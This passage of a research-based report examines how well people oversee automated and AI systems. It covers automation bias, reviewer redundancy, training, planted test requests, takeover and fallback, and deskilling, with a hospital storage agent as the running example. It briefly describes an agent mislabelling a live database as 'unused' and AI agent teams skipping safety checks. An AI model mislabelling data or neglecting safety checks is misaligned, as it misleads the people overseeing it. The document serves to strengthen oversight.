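None of these experiments followed experienced staff who answer a few serious prompts about systems they know. To find out whether such staff read the prompts properly, researchers could randomly assign administrators at several hospitals to a short approval list that produces about three prompts a week or a long one that produces 30 a day. Both groups would occasionally get the same planted deletion requests, at moments chosen in advance. The researchers would count the bad requests that each group caught and the good ones it refused. The study would run for at least a year so that the novelty wore off.

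The test would need more administrators than one hospital employs. To distinguish a catch rate of 70 per cent from one of 50 per cent reliably, each group would need to receive about 93 planted requests. Each administrator on the short list would see seven or eight a year, assuming three prompts a week for 50 weeks and one planted request in every 20 prompts. That group would therefore need at least 12 administrators, and more if some are much more careful than others.

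One planted request in 20 is still far above the real rate, so the researchers could give part of the short-list group one in 50 and see whether the catch rate fell. If administrators with the short list still caught most of the bad requests, advocates of human confirmation would have the evidence they now lack. If they caught about as few as Anthropic's testers did, the hospital would do better to block permanent deletions and keep every database on separate storage for a month before erasing it.

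## Do a second crew member or training reduce over-reliance?

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested a second crew member and training in the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four short simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. As in Skitka's other flight experiment, they knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times.

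In each pair, the pilot kept the moving target centred and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, but also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another third that they must. The last third also had to check, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, which errors this causes and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

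Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, and the "Verify" label made no difference. Skitka reports that students who could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59, reliably fewer than either other group. Nothing changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

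Adding a second crew member helped much less than an independent check would have. Across the experiment, crews followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two people each had a 54 per cent chance of being fooled, independently of each other, both would be fooled 29 per cent of the time, or on fewer than two of the six instructions. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it is unlikely to have missed one that large.

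The co-pilots' multiplication problems may explain part of this, since people miss more automation failures when they have other work. The students also had no training in crew resource management. But two-person crews of professional pilots still made both kinds of error in a parallel simulator study at NASA. All the pilots in that study flew in pairs, so it can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

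### Why two people may check less than one

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom, during which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could.

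A related effect is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), measured how much people check an automated system when they share the checking with someone else. Thirty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Besides doing two tasks of their own, they had to check an automatic controller by opening two readings for each of its 144 decisions. Some participants believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count.

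People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who shared the task each checked 85. Checking declined slightly during the session among people who shared the task and rose slightly among those working alone. Pairs covered 125 decisions between them, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked as many decisions as people did alone, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added roughly half the expected gain, though the experiment had too few pairs to measure this precisely.

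The controller never failed in that experiment, but it did in two experiments described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined score was no better than that of one person working alone. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than a single person. An earlier paper, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people who shared the task checked less and missed more surprise failures, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

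Adding still more people could reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose one technician catches 70 per cent of bad deletion requests, and each extra colleague lowers everyone's individual catch rate by 15 percentage points. Two technicians would then catch 80 per cent between them, three 78 per cent and four only 68 per cent, fewer than one technician alone. Cymek and colleagues cite a similar calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Nobody has measured this drop among people who approve an AI agent's actions, so the point at which another reviewer does harm is unknown.

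The hospital could reduce loafing by making one technician responsible for each request, instead of letting two share a queue. It could also use the action record to tell technicians privately how often they opened a database's write history before approving its deletion. This may work less well with experienced staff, since professional pilots did not clearly perform better when researchers made them more accountable.

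Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents too. The teams were less likely than a single agent to check whether the finished system was safe. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the system, helped most when a coordinating agent also wrote a safety specification.

### When a second check is independent

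If one reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and a second, working independently, catches 70 per cent of the rest, together they catch 91 per cent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this example but notes that people who check the same work are rarely independent. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

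*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors (*m*) and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 9 per cent of errors get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, 19.5 per cent do. If *ρ* is 1, the reviewers miss the same errors, so the second catches none that the first missed.

In the earlier example, one deletion request in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong deletion costs the hospital €500,000. An independent second reviewer would save an average of €105 per request. With a correlation of 0.5, the saving would be about €52, still far more than the €5 the review costs. So a second check on grave actions can be worthwhile even when it is far from independent, as long as it doesn't make the first reviewer careless.

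Cymek tested whether it matters if the second person sees the first one's answer. In one experiment, 60 people searched blurred images resembling mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector of the same images, but nobody saw a partner's marks. There was no sign that people made less effort when they believed they had a partner. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, while pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, but only three in 320 images.

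In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that a reliable partner had supposedly made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. The marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, leaving the second inspectors to find nine targets unaided. They found about as many as people working alone did, and pairs again outperformed individuals.

Seeing the first answer therefore did little harm when people had only one task. It did more harm in two earlier experiments that Cymek summarises, where people also had two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less, although the pairs still found more defects than one person. Those who didn't see the verdicts checked as much as people working alone. The hospital's technicians also have phones to answer, so the second technician should decide before seeing the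 first one's decision.

A very good first reviewer may also make the second one less careful. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. Interviews with hospital staff about double-checking drug doses point to similar risks, including deferring to senior colleagues and skipping the second check under time pressure.

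Two reviewers who depend on the same faulty information can make the same mistake, even if the second never sees the first's answer. Suppose two administrators sit in separate rooms and each sees only the database's name, its size and the agent's label, "unused". Both will probably approve the deletion of "ward7_test_copy", because neither can see that the ward wrote to it four minutes ago. The hospital's record would show two separate approvals, even though both reflect the same mistake. The check would be more independent if the second administrator read the server's own log or phoned the ward, without seeing the agent's label.

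The EU's rule on biometric identification, which requires at least two people to verify a match separately, deals with only part of this problem. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same wrong face may well make the same mistake. A second officer who instead checked whether the suspect was at work on the day of the crime would be much less likely to repeat it.

### Practice, divided attention and warnings

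More practice with a reliable system doesn't seem to make people check it more. In flight-simulation experiments, up to 60 minutes of practice did not reduce complacency. This isn't very surprising, because people who practise with an aid that never fails get better at their other tasks and also learn that checking the aid is a waste of time.

Since people miss failures mainly when their attention is divided, trainers could instead teach them to divide it better. In variable-priority training, people do several tasks at once, and the trainer keeps changing which one matters most. A technician might spend ten minutes putting phone calls first and the next ten putting deletion requests first, to learn how much attention each needs. Daniel Gopher and colleagues used this kind of training in a computer game. In *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight* (1994), they found that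 Israeli air force cadets who had played it for ten hours later flew better than cadets who had not. So people can learn attention skills that carry over to real work. However, flying gave the cadets constant feedback, whereas an approver may wait months for the next bad request.

Explaining automation bias costs very little, and it reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment. Students who were given the explanation rejected 57 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with 36 per cent for those who were told only that they could check. If the hospital's administrators improved as much, the training would save about €104 per deletion request, or roughly €16,200 a year at three requests a week. They may improve less than the students did, and the gain may not last a year.

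Telling people to check was less effective than giving them a reason to. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about AI errors also increased checking, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly too, but that is weak evidence that they chose better.

### Meeting failures in training

People may take a warning more seriously after they have seen the system fail. In a fault-diagnosis experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), all 24 participants knew that the aid could make mistakes, but only half saw wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that 21 per cent of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That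 is only five people, too few to show how many errors the training prevented.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis and repair. The researchers excluded one student who did not follow the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it stayed silent on two of ten faults. Each student then dealt with 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

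| Measure | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had only heard a warning mostly missed the first silent failure, but more than three-quarters caught the second. After missing a fault themselves, they did about as well as the group that had experienced missed alarms in training. With training, the hospital's staff can miss their first failure on a copy of the system instead of on a live ward.

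But experiencing missed alarms did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. Conversely, Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed and keep trusting the others. This may be sensible if the functions differ in reliability, but people who have never seen a function fail know little about how reliable it is.

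The hospital's exercises should therefore include each kind of failure that concerns its staff, because a technician who has practised only one kind might still miss the others. In one exercise, the backup monitor could show a green light while the backups are empty. In another, the agent could label a live database "unused". In a third, the agent could cite a genuine naming guide to justify a bad deletion.

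Looking up the right information doesn't always prevent a mistake. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20 per cent had checked everything they needed to disprove it. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, people may follow wrong advice because they don't check enough, because they notice the contrary evidence but discount it, or because they look at that evidence without taking it in.

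A rule that administrators must open the write history addresses only the first of these. The approval screen could address the third by making them type in the time of the last database write. Training could address discounting by showing them cases in which the log was right and the agent was wrong, and having them explain why they would believe one over the other.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

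The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems odd given the experiments just described, especially since Dietrich Manzey co-wrote the review and the two 2008 papers.

The statement is right if "prevent" means "eliminate". Skitka's best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and some participants in both 2008 experiments followed a wrong diagnosis after training. But training still helped. Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, and experience of missed alarms reduced misses of the first silent failure from 80 to 18 per cent. Kupfer and colleagues also cite another review, of decision-support software for doctors, that lists training and information among the successful remedies.

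These experiments were small and most participants were students, so the gains may differ for professionals. The results agree that training works narrowly, helping with the kind of error it covers. Nobody has found a short course that makes people generally careful with automation.

### Teaching people to check AI output

Recent trials with language models give less reason to think that general courses help. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. Students followed the wrong suggestions 52 per cent of the time. Reading the text did not reliably reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of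 the correct suggestions.

The result supports the earlier concern that general suspicion can lower a team's accuracy. The text apparently made students doubt ChatGPT more without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. However, reading a text is a weak form of training, and students solving puzzles have little reason to be careful.

A longer course doesn't guarantee protection either. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors, even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

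Nobody seems to have directly compared training on realistic errors with a display like the traffic light that raised doctors' scores in the follow-up trial. The hospital could reasonably use both, because a display can show the technician which requests to suspect and training can teach them how to investigate.

### Planted errors in airport screening

Airport security has built planted errors into daily work because real weapons are rare in hand luggage. In 2023, American screeners found 6,737 guns among about 858 million passengers, or roughly one for every 127,000. A screener could work for years without seeing one, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

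Threat image projection is meant to counter this. Software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks the bag as suspicious, the software shows that the threat was artificial and removes it so the screener can inspect the real contents. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. According to Cymek, the purpose is to help screeners detect more of the extremely rare real threats by making threats seem more common.

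The system lets managers measure detection during ordinary shifts, which they could not otherwise do. Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter used it this way in *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (2007) and found that regular computer-based training improved detection of the projected threats. Managers can use the results to choose which kinds of weapon to cover in the next training session.

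It's much harder to show that projected threats help screeners find real ones. Nobody knows how many real weapons get through, and airports can't run experiments with real bombs. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after the country adopted threat image projection. Those tests covered body searches as well as bags, so they don't show that the projected images failed. But good scores on projected threats can't replace a test of the whole checkpoint.

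Screeners may also learn to score well on the test images without getting any better at finding real threats, such as a knife under a laptop. A screener who sees a small set of images repeatedly can come to recognise particular pictures. In 2004 US congressional auditors reported that the American system had about 2,400 images, up from about 200 in an earlier version. Artificial threats can also look fake, for example if a knife seems to float outside the suitcase.

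The auditors also reported that officials had switched the system off after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they feared that screeners would mistake projected threats for real ones and cause delays or panic. The opposite mistake would be worse in the hospital, where a technician who took a real deletion request for a test might approve it to save time. The approval service should treat planted requests exactly like real ones until the technician answers, and the correct response to any doubtful request should be refusal.

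The hospital could divide its planted requests into familiar and new types to find out whether technicians are only learning to pass the test. If they catch 90 per cent of requests with misleading database names but only 40 per cent of those that quietly shorten how long data is kept, they have learned to check names rather than whole requests. The safety officer could base new planted requests on recent near misses and stop using any that staff have started to joke about.

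The hospital should be slow to judge individuals by these scores. A technician who catches 14 of 20 planted requests scores 70 per cent, but their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 per cent. Two technicians would need very different scores before a manager could be confident that one was better.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments ended on the day of the training. Skitka's students flew for about 33 minutes, and Bahner and colleagues tested theirs for 100 minutes. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, automation failures affected people more strongly than good experience with the aid did, which suggests that the effect of a failure may last for a while. But a technician may see thousands of problem-free requests between failures, far more than in any laboratory session.

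Cymek expects loafing to be worse in real work, where shifts are long, tasks are routine and people get little feedback. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in their own workplaces, partly because laboratory participants know someone is watching them.

One of the few long trials of planted errors in real work used fake phishing emails, which employers send to test whether staff click on dangerous links. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital group through ten rounds of these emails over eight months. Employees trained after clicking failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received no training. Most people who reached a training page left it within a minute.

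This is a reason not to plant errors and then show people a lesson they won't read. It may apply less to deletion requests, because an administrator handles those as part of the job and can discuss a mistake with a colleague the same day, while most employees see an email test as an interruption.

The missing trial would spend at least a year following experienced people who oversee an AI system. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One would receive an explanation of automation bias, another would receive the same explanation and practise on realistic failures, and the third would continue as before. Half of each trained group would repeat the training every three months. After one, six and twelve months, researchers would test everyone with new kinds of planted error, including missed alarms and wrong advice. A separate comparison could assign some requests to a second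 reviewer who sees the first decision and others to one who doesn't.

A single hospital has too few technicians for all of this, but it could still learn something by staggering its training. It could train a randomly chosen half of them in January and the rest in July, and give everyone the same planted requests in between. By June it would have a rough idea of whether the January group still caught more bad requests, and the only drawback for the other technicians would be a six-month wait for training.

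## Can people take over when the AI stops or fails?

On 14 May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down its IT systems to contain a ransomware attack, and hospital staff went back to pen and paper. The service needed about four months to restore all its servers. Working by hand is the most familiar of four fallback modes.

Simpler automation can take over from the full system. On an Airbus A330, computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. If they lose reliable speed data, they switch to "alternate law", in which they still carry out the pilot's commands but may no longer prevent a stall.

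The system can also stop in a safe state. The American trading firm Knight Capital had software that shut down certain trading strategies when they passed set profit and loss limits, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC is the US financial markets regulator.)

Another team can take over the work. When a contractor set fire to an air traffic control centre near Chicago in September 2014, neighbouring centres handled its airspace for more than two weeks.

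Many systems combine these modes. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, stops after repeated blocks and returns to manual approval.

### Choosing a fallback

The choice depends mainly on whether stopping is itself safe and how much time there is.

| | Seconds to act | Minutes or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | Stop automatically, as a trading system can | Stop, then let a person restart the system or do the work by hand |
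| Stopping is dangerous | Keep simpler automation running while a person takes over, as on an aircraft | Work by hand or pass the job to another team |

One organisation may need several fallback modes. A hospital's storage agent can stop deleting databases at any time without hurting anyone, but the wards must keep giving medication, so nurses need printed charts.

A person can be the fallback only if

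*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(available)

If the agent crashes when a runaway job is 12 minutes from filling the disk, the ward systems will fail before the on-call technician can pause the job. The technician needs 15 minutes: three to see the alert, ten to log in and find the cause, and two to pause the job. The authority list lets the agent pause such a job on its own, but that doesn't help once the agent has crashed. The hospital needs a small separate program that pauses the largest job when the disk is nearly full.

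### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and can't correct for wind or current. The ship drifted off course by about half a nautical mile an hour until it ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

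The crew could easily have missed the change. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot could not detect this, according to an NTSB letter on the accident. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map display still showed the ship on its planned route.

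The officers had other checks, but most relied on the same information. One alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's estimate. Once the satellite signal was gone, both used the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using figures from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned earlier, and concluded that the officers had not properly compared the two systems.

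The officers also had visual warnings. The second officer never saw an expected buoy but told the ship's master that he had. Lookouts reported unusual red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but he did nothing. A shallow-water alarm might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, the company's training, the equipment's design and the second officer's inaction.

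The fallback was dangerous because its output looked just like the normal output. If the map had drawn a circle of uncertainty around the ship that grew with every hour since the last satellite fix, the officers would probably have noticed. The same problem could arise in the hospital if the storage agent lost access to the databases' write history and began guessing from their names which ones were unused. If it still labelled them "unused", the technician couldn't tell that the label was now based on much weaker evidence.

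### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 knew at once that something had changed but didn't understand what. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 02:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law.

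The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The pilots could have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which advised holding a suitable nose angle and engine power until correct readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. By the time the captain returned, about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling towards the sea. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

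The French investigation agency BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) found serious problems with the information in the cockpit. The pilots received no clear message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. Guidance bars on their displays disappeared and returned several times, and may have made the wrong control movements look right. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning used and it stopped, so silence could mean either that the stall was over or that it had become very deep.

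The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The BEA also criticised the wider assumption that a surprised crew will steady the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure. These pilots could do neither, and each failure made the other worse.

In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, but an appeals court convicted both in May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The ruling goes further than the findings of the investigators, who included the pilots' actions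 among the causes but did not set out to assign blame. It fits the argument that an organisation should be held responsible for a takeover it did not prepare people to make.

A handover between air traffic control teams failed that night too, as the flight was leaving Brazilian-controlled airspace for Senegal's. The Brazilian controller expected the controller in Dakar to call if the aircraft didn't appear, but that controller was waiting to hear from Cape Verde. Madrid and Brest sent the first emergency messages about six hours after the crash. An earlier alert could not have prevented the accident, but in other cases it could matter a great deal to survivors. A team should stay responsible for the work until the next team confirms that it has taken over.

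### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital could have limited the damage from a software malfunction by stopping trading. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last, which still contained an old, defective function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without tracking which customer orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

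The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it from the market. Senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits or raise an alarm. One account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. They weren't meant as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

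Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function there as well and made the problem worse.

The safest first step would have been to disconnect the system and investigate afterwards. This would not have undone the trades, but it would have prevented more. The equivalent for the hospital's agent is to revoke its credentials automatically after, say, five deletion attempts in ten minutes. The technician on duty should also be able to stop the agent without asking a manager or knowing what is wrong. If the stop turns out to be needless, the hospital loses an afternoon of storage cleaning, so nobody should be punished for it.

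### Takeover times in driving

Researchers have measured takeover most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, puts the average takeover time at a little under three seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road.

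Designers have to plan for drivers who take much longer than average to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. When the drivers had only been watching the road, the median time was about 4.6 seconds, but the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. When they had been reading, the median rose to about six seconds.

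Drivers who have taken back the wheel may also not have full control yet. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers in a simulator needed up to about 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates on motorway-type roads. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and countries later extended it to 130. When the driver has to take over, the system must issue a warning and make it more insistent within four seconds. It must keep driving while it waits, and give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

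A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system must keep driving competently after it alerts the driver to take over. The autopilot on flight 447, by contrast, handed over control immediately. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but the car would have begun to stop before the slowest took over. Stopping on a motorway isn't very safe, but it's safer than continuing with nobody driving.

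The rule wouldn't help when the system doesn't detect a problem and gives no warning. According to a column in The Straits Times, almost 30 per cent of people in a Volvo experiment let a semi-autonomous car hit an object. Trent Victor and colleagues reported the research in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

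Of the 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the object. It had driven well for half an hour, which gave them reason to trust it, and they had no clear sign that it couldn't handle this situation.

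In drills, a hospital should measure how long technicians take to make the first correct intervention after the agent stops or fails. Checking only whether they are looking at its screen won't show whether they can take over in time. If most technicians need nine minutes but one in 20 needs half an hour, a plan that allows ten minutes will sometimes fail.

### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. The clinics then used the AI for examinations on some days but not on others.

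The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

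The design can't show that AI caused the drop. The clinics also became much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. This was partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations could explain some of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

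"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If AI was responsible, it is more plausible that they had got used to its highlights and searched less carefully without them.

The result could also affect how to read trials of the AI itself, because a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI may overstate its benefit if their unaided work has got worse. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it. Before that, they had found them in 28.4 per cent. After adjustment, the difference between 28.4 per cent and the 25.3 per cent found with AI could be due to chance.

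A Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

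| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed reliably between the first period and the last. But the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The less experienced doctors were also learning over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss.

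Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once people stop using AI altogether. This is reassuring for a clinic that gives up its AI permanently, but less so for one whose AI fails during regular use, which is closer to the Polish situation.

Other studies are also less worrying. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better examinations. Sánchez concludes that the research doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance on AI is.

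Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft held up fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

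Precise manual control can fade too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice and training mattered more than total experience, and long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, generally did worse than short-haul pilots.

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose both physical skill and knowledge therefore has some support. The loss of knowledge matters more for people who oversee AI agents, because their work depends on judgement rather than precise movements.

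### What practice achieves

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest such practice keeps pilots' control precise. But flying by hand on a clear day, after choosing to switch off the autopilot, prepares pilots poorly for losing the autopilot in a storm.

Familiar drills do not fully prepare people for surprises. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls. The pilots responded well when the emergencies occurred as they usually did in training, but more slowly and less consistently when they came as a surprise. More varied training may help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots unpredictable, varied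 exercises and another ten predictable ones. The first group did better in a later surprise test, although 20 pilots are too few to show how large the benefit is.

Hospitals practise for computer failures with downtime drills, in which staff work without electronic records for a few hours. Dean Sittig and colleagues surveyed 50 American healthcare institutions for *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity* (2014) and found that 96 per cent had had an unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70 per cent had had one that lasted more than eight hours.

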